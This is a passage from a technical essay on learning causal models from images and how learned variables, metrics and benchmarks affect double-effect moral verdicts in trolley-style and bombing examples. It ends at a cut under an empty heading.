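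### From averages to a single case

Even with the right graph and unlimited experiments, we may not know whether a harm was a but-for cause in a particular case. Komanduri and colleagues describe Pearl's hierarchy of observations, interventions and counterfactuals, in which each level contains information that the one below cannot express. Joshi and colleagues apply the hierarchy to language models. An experiment may show that changing a model's internal activity alters how often it refuses harmful requests, but this doesn't establish that the change would have made the model refuse a particular request it complied with.

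Suppose engineers test the loop with dummies in place of people. The five dummies at the end "survive" in 80% of trials when the trolley hits a dummy on the loop. They survive in 40% of trials when the loop is empty, because the trolley sometimes stops by itself. Here are two ways 100 trials could produce those averages.

| When the five would survive | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| With or without a hit | 40 | 20 |
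| Only with a hit | 40 | 60 |
| Only without a hit | 0 | 20 |
| Never | 20 | 0 |

Both models have the same arrow from H to R and predict the same result for every experiment. They differ in how often the hit was a but-for cause of the rescue in the 80 trials where the trolley hit the dummy and the five survived. In model A it was a but-for cause in 40 of those trials, a probability of 0.5, and in model B it was in 60, a probability of 0.75. Repeating the experiment would not show which model is right, because engineers can run each trial with a hit or without one, but not both.

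*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) shows how to calculate the range that such data allow. If p₁ is the survival rate with a hit and p₀ the rate without one, and p₁ is the larger, the range for this kind of experiment is

(p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ probability of but-for causation ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

With rates of 0.8 and 0.4, this gives a range of exactly 0.5 to 0.75, so models A and B are the two extremes. Further assumptions can reduce the range to a single value. For example, if a hit never prevents a rescue, only model A is possible.

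Information about the particular trial can also give an answer. For example, if a light trolley stops when it hits something and a heavy one doesn't, anyone who knows the equation and that trolley's weight can work out what would have happened without the hit. This is why Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals begins by inferring the outside influences, such as the trolley's weight.

HERA avoids this step because its models, as Lindner and colleagues define them, have no outside influences apart from the choice of action, so the equations determine every consequence once the agent has chosen. The person who writes the model must already know that the trolley is light, whereas a program that learned the model from video would have to infer it.

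### Learning a graph from pictures of dominoes

*Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that goes from images to a causal graph and then to counterfactual predictions. The main example has seven variables: a pusher, four dominoes, a bell and a lamp. Each affects the next, and structural equations determine how the computer draws the scene.

The system gets the meaning of its variables from labels, which give the values of all seven variables for every ordinary training image. Its variational autoencoder pulls each coordinate towards a bell curve centred on the label instead of on zero, so one coordinate follows the first domino, another the second, and so on. The system still has to learn the graph's arrows and the equations. It assumes that the graph has no cycles, that no common cause is missing, and that the data are faithful to the graph.

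Even with labels, the encoder's readings can be slightly wrong. Suppose it reads a tilt of 20 degrees as 17. If someone asks what would happen at 20 degrees and the program sets the coordinate to 20, it will be predicting the effects of a steeper tilt. Ding and colleagues correct this by setting each variable in turn to known values, checking that it has reached them, and recording the images. They then fit a correction for each coordinate z:

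T(z) = gz + b + Σ wₗ tanh(z − κₗ)

The terms in the sum bend the line at five fixed points, κₗ. The slope g must be greater than the sum of the absolute values of the weights wₗ so that T always rises. The program can therefore reverse the correction when it turns its predictions back into an image.

The remaining steps are as follows:

1. Run independence tests on the corrected readings from 6,000 ordinary images. These give a set of links, some of them still without a direction.
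2. Choose the variable with the most undirected links, set it to a range of values, and record what happens.
3. Direct each link by comparing responses. With data on both variables, the main rule draws an arrow from A to B if setting A gives a correlation of more than 0.15 with B, setting B gives one of less than 0.15 with A, and the two differ by at least 0.05.
4. Work out any other directions that follow. If A causes B, B has an undirected link to C, and B is not a collider, then B must cause C.
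5. Repeat until every link has a direction or the allowance of experiments runs out.
6. Fit a linear equation for each variable in terms of its direct causes, leaving out records in which an experimenter set that variable.

To answer a counterfactual question, the program encodes an image and calculates a residual for each variable that has causes, which is the variable's reading minus the value its equation predicts. Suppose the equation for the fourth domino is 0.8 times the reading for the third, and the image gives readings of 1 for the third and 1.1 for the fourth. The residual for the fourth is 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3. If we set the third domino to 0, the prediction for the fourth is 0 + 0.3 = 0.3. This follows Pearl's three steps, with residuals as estimates of the outside influences. The program doesn't answer any questions until every link in the graph has a direction.

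### Extra images and extra interventions

In a controlled test on the domino chain, the initial graph contained the right six links but no directions, because of Markov equivalence. A chain of seven variables has no colliders, so any of the seven could be the starting point, with all the arrows pointing away from it.

Using three separately trained encoders, Ding and colleagues then added either more ordinary images or the same number of images from interventions. With 1,800 or 3,600 extra ordinary images, all six links remained undirected every time. With the intervention images, the program recovered the complete graph for all three encoders.

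Choosing the interventions actively did not help. Setting the variables in a fixed order took 1,800 records each time, while the active method took 3,600 for two of the three encoders. In another test, the active method used 10,800 records on one encoder without finishing. Setting the first domino should have had no effect on the pusher, but the measured correlation was 0.1523, just above the threshold of 0.15. The program therefore left that link undirected and kept setting the pusher, which could not change that correlation.

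Guessing the direction of a causal link can cause as much error as leaving the link out. In a separate comparison on the domino chain, the average counterfactual error was 0.17 with both the learned graph and the true one. When the program used only passive data and chose the directions those data left undetermined by a fixed rule, the error rose to 0.70, no better than with no links. On a pick-and-place task, where colliders determine the direction of four of the five arrows, the same rule did as well as using interventions.

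### Errors in the learned graphs

Ding and colleagues compared their system with two earlier ones, CausalVAE and ILCM, across a range of scenes. CausalVAE, which Mengyue Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, also learns from labelled variables. ILCM (implicit latent causal model) is the network that Brehmer and colleagues trained on before-and-after pairs. CAUSAL3D is a benchmark of images for causal learning, and CausalWorld is a simulator for robots that handle objects. The table gives the number of missing, extra and reversed arrows.

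| Scene | Ding and colleagues | CausalVAE | ILCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino chain, seven variables | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Simulated physical dominoes, four variables | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Pick-and-place | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Ball on a tilting beam | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Gears | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| CAUSAL3D, spring | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| CAUSAL3D, seesaw | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| CausalWorld | 4 | 11 | 16 |

The new system made no errors on physical dominoes and pick-and-place, but ILCM did better on the beam and the gears. The new system's score for ranking true arrows above false ones, where 1 is perfect, was only 0.24 on the spring and 0.28 on CausalWorld.

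These figures are hard to reconcile with other results in the same paper, where the system recovered the whole graph in all eight runs on the domino chain, all eight on the gears, and seven of eight on the beam. The experiments used different amounts of data and different rules for directing links, and the rules can greatly affect recovery. When Ding and colleagues replaced a more careful statistical rule with fixed thresholds, the number of runs that recovered the whole graph for the domino chain fell from eight to four.

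The comparison is also weak evidence about ILCM in general. In one pick-and-place run, ILCM gave almost the same representation for every image. On the physical dominoes, an instruction to topple the first domino changed ILCM's output about 1/400 as much as it changed the simulator's image. Ding and colleagues attribute these results to their single-run adaptations and draw no conclusion about the method's limits.

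Calibration improved the readings more than the predictions. On the domino chain, it reduced the error in reading a variable by 42% and the error in predicted effects on the other variables by 9%. Those predictions improved for two of the three encoders. A straight-line correction did slightly better for settings within the usual range. On the gears, both corrections made the predicted effects worse.

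### Holding a domino upright

The test closest to a but-for question uses the physical dominoes. A simulator computes the collisions, and each of the four variables records whether a domino has fallen by the end. Given an image of what happened, the program must draw what would have happened if someone had held a chosen domino upright or made it fall. The simulator then replays the scene from the same starting point. The table gives the average pixel error, in thousandths.

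| Method | Held upright | Made to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Average response of later dominoes | 1.282 | 0.478 |
| Same, but keeping the case's residuals | 0.997 | 0.850 |
| Changing only the chosen domino | 1.064 | 1.682 |
| CausalVAE | 1.051 | 1.523 |

The version of the program that Ding and colleagues used for their main comparison did best when a domino fell but worst when it stayed upright. It replaced each later domino's state with the average response to its causes. In one example, a later domino had fallen independently, but the program wrongly changed that domino's state when the first one stayed upright. A double-effect reasoner that made this mistake could conclude that a rescue depended on a harm when the rescue would have happened anyway.

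Keeping the residuals reduced the problem. In a separate test on the seven-variable chain, dropping them made the error in the other variables' encoded values almost 12 times larger. But one image may not show what made a particular domino fall, so Ding and colleagues do not claim that the program identifies the true counterfactual for each case. The figures in the table come from only two completed runs. A third produced an undirected link, so the program could not answer any questions.

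### Putting HERA's question to the domino system

Nobody appears to have connected a system like this to HERA, so the assessment here is an inference from how each one works. Suppose the second domino is a valuable vase, so that its fall is bad, and the bell calls an ambulance for someone who needs it. HERA's ban on harmful means asks whether the bell would still have rung if the vase had stayed upright and the agent had still pushed the first domino. The program could answer as follows:

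1. Encode an image of what happened and calculate the residuals.
2. Leave the pusher as it was and set the vase to upright.
3. Recompute the variables that come after the vase.
4. Check whether the bell, which rang in the original case, is now silent.

If the bell is silent in the counterfactual, the vase's fall was a means to the ambulance. The program needs only the predicted values to reach this verdict, so errors in drawing the counterfactual image would not affect it.

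If nobody has performed the act yet, there is no image to encode. The program could instead draw a set of residuals from its training data, predict the result of the push, and repeat the prediction with the same residuals but the vase held upright. The share of draws in which the bell depended on the vase would give a probability that the harm is a means. This would fit how HERA handles uncertainty about models.

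The method would probably fail first at finding the links. In the simplest trolley scene, L, H and R always have the same value. Any two of them look independent once we know the third, so the initial tests can't reliably show which links to keep. The program uses later interventions only to set the direction of the links it kept. If it drops the link between the harm and the rescue, it won't restore that link, even after an experiment in which preventing the harm also prevents the rescue, and every loop would look like a switch. Recordings in which people pull the lever and the trolley hits nobody would help, but only if the program had them before it chose the links.

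The linear equations would cause trouble next. The loop's equation, R := L × H, is not linear. If the data contain all four combinations of L and H equally often, the best linear fit is

R = −0.25 + 0.5L + 0.5H

When someone pulls the lever and the trolley hits the person, the equation predicts a survival value of 0.75 for the five. They actually survive, so the residual is 0.25. Keeping that residual but removing the hit gives −0.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.5, halfway between death and survival. The program therefore couldn't apply the but-for test to determine whether the five would have died without the hit, even though its causal arrows would be right. Equations that let the effect of one variable depend on another would solve this problem.

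Rejecting incomplete graphs is a sensible precaution for a moral reasoner, since guessing an arrow's direction could cause a means to be misclassified as a side effect. But the rule is stricter than necessary. When the only undirected link is between the pusher and the first domino, the program could still work out whether the bell depends on the vase, but it rejects the graph because that one link has no direction.

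The method used to prevent the harm during training also matters. Ding and colleagues check that a domino has reached the intended state, but they note that a physical action may affect other things by routes that the four variables leave out. At the junction, a barrier in front of the person, like the safety net considered earlier, also stops the trolley, so the five survive without the hit, as the switch model predicts. If the training data contained only barriers, the program would learn that the rescue does not depend on the hit, and HERA would permit the pull in the loop case.

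## Tests on systems whose true causes are known

Ordinary video of the switch case and the loop case can look the same, so a program that has learned the wrong causal model may still predict every recording correctly. Researchers can catch this error only if they already know the true causes and can compare them with what the program learned. They usually summarize the comparison in one or two numbers, but a representation that would mislead a double-effect reasoner can score well on any of the common measures.

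### What the scores measure

Three scores appear in most papers:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) averages the absolute correlations between the true variables and the learned coordinates, using the one-to-one pairing that gives the highest average. The best score is 1.
- R² measures how well a fitted function f predicts a true variable z from the learned coordinates ẑ. It equals 1 − Var(z − f(ẑ)) / Var(z), so 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average.
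- The structural Hamming distance counts the arrows that are missing, extra or reversed in a learned graph. Zero is best. Some researchers count a reversed arrow as two errors.

A high R² means that the representation contains information about the true variables, but each coordinate may still mix several of them. Suppose z₁ is the force with which a trolley hits someone, z₂ is the severity of the injury, and an encoder outputs 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂. These outputs determine both variables exactly, so R² is 1. But changing one output while holding the other fixed changes both force and injury, so the outputs can't serve as separate nodes for them.

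The MCC is supposed to detect this mixing. Here it would be 0.89 if force and injury were independent, but it rises to 0.99 for the same encoder if their correlation is 0.9, which is quite possible for a cause and its effect. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) proves that the MCC of a mixing encoder approaches 1 as the true variables become perfectly correlated.

Causal links between variables also inflate R². Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* that an encoder that records only a cause can score well for its effect too. If the injury equals the force plus independent noise with a tenth of the force's variance, the force alone predicts the injury with an R² of 0.91, so a representation with no coordinate for the injury could seem to have one.

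A poor encoder can also get a high MCC because of how many variables or coordinates it has. When Joshi and colleagues built encoders that kept only some of ten true variables, MCC stayed at 1 even if just one variable was left, because it is calculated only from the matched pairs. Random numbers unrelated to the true variables got an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many coordinates as samples. Using more samples fixes this second problem, and Joshi and colleagues advise researchers to publish a random encoder's score next to their own.

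None of the tested scores correctly handles a variable that several others jointly determine. In a circuit, current and resistance determine the voltage, so an encoder that omits voltage loses no information, yet its score falls. The death at the junction is similarly determined by other variables, but a reasoner applying the doctrine of double effect still needs a node for it, so the lower score would be a useful warning.

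The structural Hamming distance (lower is better) has a different fault, in that it can favor methods that draw few arrows. *CausalArena* (2026) compares methods for learning graphs on a physical system with 57 true arrows, giving each method the variables. One method found none of the arrows and had a distance of 57. GIES, a standard method for data with interventions, found 72% of them but had a distance of 71, because more than half of the arrows it drew were wrong. In *EML-CD* (2026), a method that found no true arrows had a distance of 7, and one that found half of them had a distance of 8. To a double-effect reasoner using a graph without arrows, every harm would look like a side effect.

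Yao and colleagues obtained a distance of zero between the learned and true graphs from a representation that still mixed its variables, so they recommend scoring the variables whenever the graph is scored.

### The light tunnel

Both of those graph comparisons used data from a light tunnel, a long box with a lamp at one end and a camera at the other. Juan Gamella, Simon Bing and Jakob Runge used it to test causal representation learning in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025). A computer sets the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of two polarizing filters between the lamp and the camera. These five inputs are the true causes, which a method has to recover from the images and from sensors along the tunnel.

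The camera image gets brighter roughly in proportion to the lights, until the centre is overexposed. The filters scale the light by about cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles, so the image is brightest when they line up and darkest when they are at right angles. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the filters' frames form a ring at the edge of the image that reveals each angle separately.

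To check that the images contain enough information to predict the inputs, Gamella and colleagues trained a small network on images labelled with the true inputs. On new images, its predictions had an R² of 0.976 for one dataset and 0.914 for another. They also built a simulated control, in which equations replace the sensors and a small neural network generates the images from the same five inputs. The control has no noise, unlike the real tunnel, where the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera and sensors add errors.

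They then tested one method from each of three families: the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, which compares ordinary data with data from interventions; the multiview method, which looks for what several recordings share; and CITRIS, which learns from video and a list of the variables each intervention targeted.

For the contrastive method, the computer drew the inputs from linear equations with Gaussian noise, as the theorem requires, and shifted the average of one input at a time. This gave 60,000 images from six datasets. For CITRIS, the inputs changed over 100,000 time steps. At each step, green drifted towards red's previous value and blue drifted towards green's previous value, except that at 70% of the steps the computer set one input to a random value. The table gives averages over five training runs. For CITRIS, "own input" measures how well each group of coordinates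 predicted the input assigned to it, and "other input" is the highest score for any other pairing.

| Method and score | Ideal | Real tunnel | Simulated control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, MCC | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive, graph distance | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS, R² for own input | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS, R² for other input | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on the control but failed on the real images, where its five runs also produced very different graphs. CITRIS failed on both, although it had scored close to ideal on its developers' rendered objects.

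The multiview result is odd because the method recovered the three colours but did poorly on the filter angles. It received the camera image, a group of readings that depend only on the colours, and one sensor for each angle. It should have recovered the colours from what the image shares with the colour readings, and each angle from what the image shares with that angle's sensor. In the search over training settings, the averages with the main experiment's learning rate and batch size were 0.81 for red, 0.70 for green and 0.88 for blue, but only about 0.38 for each angle.

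Yet the angles should have been easier to recover than the colours. Each angle sensor gives an almost exact copy of the angle, whereas the colour readings break one of the theorem's assumptions, because different colour settings can produce similar readings. The encoders for the angle sensors learned the angles, but the image encoder did not, although the same network predicted both angles with an R² of 0.993 when trained on the true values. Gamella and colleagues suggest that colours are easier to find because a digital image already stores red, green and blue separately, but they call this a guess made after seeing the results.

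### Wrong assumptions or failed training

A method can fail because the data break its assumptions or because training never reaches the solution that the theorem describes. The control helps distinguish these causes. Gamella and colleagues had matched the inputs and interventions to each method's requirements, so only the assumptions about the process that turns inputs into images could still fail. Replacing that process with the simulator restored most of the contrastive method's performance. They conclude that the method is very sensitive to noise in the images, perhaps because noise makes interventions hard to detect.

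This is good evidence that the real images violated an assumption. Noise may not be the only cause, because the simulator also smooths out some of the fine reflections from the filter frames.

For the other two methods, real and simulated data gave nearly the same scores, and the comparison does not show what limited their performance. Gamella and colleagues reproduced synthetic experiments from the original papers, consulted the developers of the contrastive and multiview methods, and tried many training settings, but they cannot rule out that a different network or more data would have helped. For CITRIS, they also left out a step that its developers had used to choose among trained models, because it requires the true values of the variables.

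The paper was corrected after discussions with Francesco Locatello, one of the multiview method's developers, and others. The corrected version clarifies that different inputs do produce different images, and fixes a wrong statement about R² as a score for the multiview method. It explains that, because the inputs are correlated, a method may predict an input well even if it should have ignored that input, so success is judged by the score for the shared inputs.

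The paper describes two limits on what tests in the tunnel can show. Software generated the causal links among the five inputs, so the tests cover only the step from causes to images. The tests are also informative only when a method fails, because a method that cannot handle a lamp and two filters will probably do poorly on a street scene, but passing does not show that it would do well there.

It is unclear whether any method has since recovered all five inputs from the images. Some later work on the tunnel, including *CausalArena*, *EML-CD* and *CIDER-FM* (2026), avoids the problem by starting from recorded values. *CIDER-FM* uses the same dataset to predict how the red light affects one light sensor while both filter angles are hidden.

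### Rendered scenes with many more variables

The tunnel experiments deliberately kept most assumptions true, but in practice several tend to fail together. Acartürk and colleagues list six assumptions that the strongest theorems for flexible mixing functions combine: each intervention changes one variable, it cuts that variable off from its causes, interventions come in pairs, the two in a pair differ enough, observations are independent, and the learner knows how many variables there are. A video of a street would probably violate most of these assumptions.

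*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos from 24 simulated scenes of people in rooms, physical processes, robots and traffic. Each scene has 3 to 129 causal variables, and the simulator records their true values. Users can change the causal structure to satisfy a given theorem's assumptions.

The main comparison uses three physical scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light bending as it passes through a material. The table gives averages over the three. "Sufficient change" relies on differences between labelled settings, "multiview" is the content-and-style method of von Kügelgen and colleagues, and "mechanism sparsity" favours models with few links. "Supervised" is a network trained on the true values.

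| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the four unsupervised methods kept most of the information but didn't separate the variables, the same pattern that Li and colleagues later found in robot video. This was expected for contrastive learning and the multiview method, which are guaranteed to recover only groups of variables. Sufficient change is guaranteed to recover individual variables, but only when there are at least 2n + 1 settings for n changing variables, and these scenes had only four settings.

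MCC clearly improved when Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough settings. Wrong labels for the settings lowered performance far more than missing labels did. With wrong labels, R² in the scenes with people fell to −6.8, much worse than always guessing the average.

Video was harder. Among five methods designed for sequences, the highest MCC was only 0.25 for both the scene of falling objects and the scene of a robot at work, and the highest R² was 0.65.

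The traffic scenes most resemble a moral case. Changing one car's speed can turn an uneventful drive into a crash, so the simulator could supply an act, a harm and the link between them. But the main comparisons do not include these scenes. The benchmark also lacks sensor noise, so it would not reveal the weakness that the contrastive method showed in the tunnel.

### Learned variables as measurements

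Yao and colleagues propose a replacement for the usual scores. They cite the light-tunnel study on the danger of misreading R², and Locatello is one of them, which makes their work the nearest thing to a reply to it. Their idea is to treat a learned coordinate as an instrument, like a thermometer, and to check that it measures what it should and nothing else. The score is called T-MEX, for test-based measurement exclusivity:

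1. Write down which true variables each learned variable is supposed to measure.
2. For every pair of a true and a learned variable, test whether they are still related once the values of all the other true variables are known.
3. Count the pairs for which the test disagrees with the list. Zero is best.

The second step is needed because causes predict their effects. A coordinate that records only the force of a blow is correlated with the injury. But among people hit equally hard, it does not help predict how badly each is hurt, so the test correctly finds that it does not measure the injury.

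In a simulation, Yao and colleagues wanted to estimate the effect of one recorded variable on another. A hidden variable influenced both, so they had to recover it and adjust for it. They compared a well-trained encoder, a poorly trained one, and a copy of the well-trained one with two other variables mixed in.

| Encoder | T-MEX | R² for the hidden variable |
|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 |
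| Poorly trained | 1.18 | 0.667 |
| Other variables mixed in | 2.00 | 0.939 |

The contaminated encoder scored nearly as well as the clean one on R² but worst on T-MEX. The error in the estimated effect varied with the T-MEX score.

Yao and colleagues also used real video of ants in groups of three. Researchers had exposed some of the ants to a pathogen at random to find out whether exposure changes how much ants groom one another. The team trained 2,400 models to recognize grooming and kept those that were right more than 80% of the time. A good model's output should depend on exposure only through grooming. Models that failed this test had significantly larger errors in the estimated effect of exposure (p = 0.0047), even though all of them classified frames well.

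An injury detector could go wrong in the same way. If a wagon blocks the view of the side track and the detector misses injuries mainly there, it will underestimate the harm done by pulling the lever, even if its accuracy across all frames is high.

On the measurement view, a learner can adjust for a hidden common cause using any invertible transformation of it. But to estimate the average effect of an act on a harm, the learner must either measure both directly or have extra information to fix their scales. Double effect concerns acts and harms, so this stricter requirement applies to it.

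T-MEX needs the true values of the variables for a sample of cases, and its results depend on which statistical test the researcher chooses. It would not work in the simplest trolley scene, where the hit variable always has the same value as the lever variable. Once we know one, the other has no variation left to test.

### Rerunning published methods

Scores are useful only if other people can reproduce them. In *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*, Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026) tested CausalVAE, one of the systems that Ding and colleagues used for comparison. They ran its public code ten times on each of two synthetic datasets and scored the results with the maximal information coefficient, which measures how strongly a learned coordinate is related to its true variable, on a scale up to 100.

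| Dataset | Original paper | Average of ten runs | Average of the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and its shadow | 95.1 | 69.1 | 81.2 |
| Water flowing from a tank | 72.1 | 57.3 | 74.1 |

The runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 21.7 and 26.6. On the water data, reporting only the better half of the runs would give roughly the published figure. On the pendulum data, even the better half fell well short of the published figure.

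The code for CausalVAE's experiments on photographs was missing. Those experiments used 20,000 pictures from CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities' faces. Of three later papers, one used 20,000 pictures chosen at random, another used 30,000 and the third used nearly the whole collection. The results are hard to compare without shared lists of the pictures used in each experiment.

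Sadeghi and Abd Almageed also question whether anyone knows the true causes in CelebA. They object to an arrow in one of its standard graphs from gender to whether the eyes are open. They also object to an arrow from age to baldness because some young people are bald, but this objection is weak, since a cause need not determine its effect. Their better evidence is that the graphs imply that certain pairs of traits, such as age and gender, are independent, when in the pictures they are not. To remove this mismatch, one research team discarded pictures until the data fitted the graph. Scoring a method against such a graph measures how well it agrees with whoever drew the graph.

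All the variables in these face datasets are yes-or-no, like most of the effects in a double-effect model. Many researchers still treat the face variables as continuous and produce counterfactual pictures by moving "beard" or "smile" along a scale.

Papers often report different scores, which makes it hard to tell which method is best, so Sadeghi and Abd Almageed combine eight scores into one. The combined score equals the average of the eight after each is scaled to run from 0 to 1. On the pendulum data, the β-VAE came first of three methods with 0.590 and CausalVAE came last with 0.534. CausalVAE had a much higher information coefficient than the β-VAE, but its blurry images kept it from first place.

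This average would be a poor guide for moral reasoning, because none of the eight scores checks the causal graph, and the three for counterfactuals measure how realistic or varied the pictures are. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed warn that a counterfactual picture can look realistic and still show the wrong outcome.

### A test for morally relevant scenes

None of these tests checks whether a harm was a means to a good, so we have to infer what such a test would need from the strengths and gaps of the existing ones.

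Such a test could use a model railway with dummies in place of people. In one version, the side track would lead away from the five dummies at the end of the main track. In the other, it would loop back towards them, and only a collision with the dummy on the side track would stop the trolley. That collision would save the five mechanically, whereas software created all the links between causes in the light tunnel. The camera images should not reveal which version is running, because a program could then learn to recognize the shape of the track without learning what the collision does.

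The training data would have to include runs in which someone pulls the lever and the trolley hits nobody, since the two versions differ only in those runs. Designers should prevent the hit in several ways, not only with a barrier, which would also stop the trolley. They should also pad the trolley in some runs to separate the hit from the death. By using dummies, researchers can intervene on the harm itself as often as a theorem requires.

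The number of dummies should vary, and some should be hidden for part of the run, because a reasoner needs to know who was harmed. The rig would also need the two checks that made the tunnel informative. A network trained on the true values would show whether the video contains the necessary information, and a noiseless simulation would help show whether a failure came from broken assumptions or from failed training.

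The score for each run should be the program's answer to whether the five would have been saved without the hit. Nobody can repeat a run exactly on a physical rig, so the designers would have to make the mechanism reliable enough that the answer is never in doubt.

Results should list the two kinds of error separately, because mistaking a means for a side effect permits an act that the doctrine of double effect forbids, while the opposite mistake forbids an act that it permits. If 90 of 100 test runs came from the ordinary switch version and 10 from the loop version, a program that always answered "side effect" would be right 90% of the time but would wrongly permit the act in every loop run.

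## How the labels, thresholds and grouping of learned variables change a verdict

A program could recover its variables as well as any theorem guarantees and still leave open what each variable should be called, which end of its scale is which, and where "injured" begins. Some of these gaps don't affect a double-effect verdict and others reverse it, but no published work appears to have checked which ones do. The cases below therefore apply the definitions of HERA and of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner to variables that a successful program could learn.

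### Names and order

The order of the coordinates does not affect the verdict. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) work out when two causal models can describe the same system, and prove that permuting the labels of the variables preserves every prediction about interventions. HERA likewise gives the same answer whether the death on the side track comes first or second in the list.

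The verdict depends on labeling the coordinates correctly. If someone swaps the names of the two coordinates in the ordinary switch case, throwing the switch appears to kill the five and save the one. The total falls from 4 to −4, and HERA forbids the act. A person can usually catch this mistake by changing one coordinate and looking at the decoded image.

### Which end is "alive", and where "injured" begins

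Even when a method successfully recovers the variables, it usually doesn't determine each coordinate's direction or scale, so a higher value on a survival coordinate could mean either alive or dead.

Suppose a program reads the coordinate for the person on the side track in reverse, mistaking death for survival. In the loop case, pulling the lever then seems to save that person, and their survival seems to save the five. The model contains no bad effect and the total is 1 + 5 = 6, so HERA permits an act that it forbids when the coordinate is read correctly. The causal arrow is correct in both readings. A reversed coordinate can also lead a program to forbid good acts. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a surgeon removes part of a lung because nothing else could save the patient. With the coordinate reversed, the operation would seem to exchange near-certain survival for a risk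 of death.

The same cutoff can also give different verdicts with different encoders. Suppose the severity of an injury, s, runs from 0 to 10. One encoder returns s and another returns s³/100. Both outputs run from 0 to 10 and count as perfect recoveries. If a programmer puts the cutoff halfway, at 5, people count as injured from s = 5 with the first encoder but only from about s = 7.9 with the second. If the trolley on the loop gives someone an injury of severity 6, HERA finds a harmful means with the first encoder and no harm with the second.

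### Louis's bomb

Grouping and mixing variables are more harmful, because they can remove an effect from the model. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at the table where Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. The bomb kills both of them. Louis assigns a utility of 100 to Rufus's death, 0 to Sibella's death and −200 to going to jail.

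They test for intention by checking whether Louis would still have a reason to plant the bomb if a given effect were going to happen anyway. They do not say how likely jail is, so suppose the chance is one in ten. Planting the bomb is then worth 100 − 20 = 80 to Louis. The table shows what he would get without planting it if some of the deaths were going to happen anyway. The last column is for a second Louis, also from their example, who values each death at 50.

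| Settled without the bomb | Wants only Rufus dead | Wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus dies | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella dies | 0 | 50 |
| Both die | 100 | 100 |

The first Louis loses his reason to plant the bomb as soon as Rufus's death is settled, since 100 is more than 80. He therefore intends Rufus's death but not Sibella's. The second Louis keeps his reason until both deaths are settled, so he intends both.

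Now suppose the learner returns a single variable for whether the two people die. Only the first and last rows of the table remain, because nobody can settle one death without the other. Settling both is enough to stop either Louis, so the merged model no longer distinguishes the two men and counts each as intending both deaths.

Louis fails the double-effect test either way, since he intends to kill Rufus. The verdict does change if Rufus is replaced by a munitions factory and Sibella by a civilian who lives next door. If the factory's destruction is worth 100 to a bomber, the civilian's death −30 and the mission's risk −20, the raid is worth 50. When the two effects are separate variables, settling the factory's destruction alone gives the bomber 100 without the raid, which removes the reason for it. The bomber therefore doesn't intend the civilian's death, and the raid can pass. When one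 variable covers both effects, the bomber can only settle them together, which gives 70 without the raid and also removes the reason for it. The bomber then counts as intending the death and fails the test.

HERA makes the opposite error. It assigns one value to each consequence, and the obvious value for the merged variable is 100 − 30 = 70. The variable therefore counts as a good effect, the model contains no bad effect, and HERA permits the raid. But HERA would also permit a terror bomber to kill civilians to make the enemy surrender if the learner had merged the deaths with the surrender.

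### Two coordinates and a missing death

A learner can also return the right number of coordinates without any one of them representing whether Sibella dies. For example, one coordinate could be "Rufus dies" and the other "exactly one of Rufus and Sibella dies".

| | Rufus dies | Sibella dies | Exactly one dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bomb | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bomb | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first and third columns contain all the information in the first two. Sibella dies when exactly one of the two learned coordinates is 1, so a decoder can still draw her correctly in every image. But the bomb changes only the "Rufus dies" coordinate, and no node represents her death. If an intervention sets "Rufus dies" back to 0 and leaves the other coordinate alone, Sibella also survives, as if his survival had saved her.

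The sum also omits the civilian's death. If her death in the factory version is worth −150 instead of −30, the true total for the raid is −50, and HERA forbids it. With the coordinates "factory destroyed" and "exactly one of the two happens", the raid changes only the first, so the total is 100 and HERA permits it.

Component-wise identifiability rules out this recoding because one learned coordinate depends on two true variables, but block identifiability allows it. Yao and colleagues note that a mixed block is sometimes good enough, such as when it contains only background variables that a researcher wants to adjust for. They call a set of learned variables causally valid for a question if substituting them for the true variables leaves the answer unchanged. By that standard, a double-effect reasoner could tolerate a block of weather and lighting, but not one that contains two people's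 deaths.

Adding a variable can also change a verdict. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, a student studies to get good grades, which lead to a job. Studying has a utility of −1 for her, and the grades and the job have a utility of 10 each. If the grades were guaranteed, she would get the job too and would not study, so by their definition she intends the grades but not the job. They then add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, and assign the grades' utility to it instead. If only the accomplishment or only the job were guaranteed, she would still study, because studying gives her 19 and not studying gives her 10. If both were guaranteed, she would not study, so she now intends the job. If the job is replaced with a rival's disgrace, she passes a test that forbids intending harm with three variables and fails it with four, although she wants the same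 things in both models.

### When a coarse model gives the same answers

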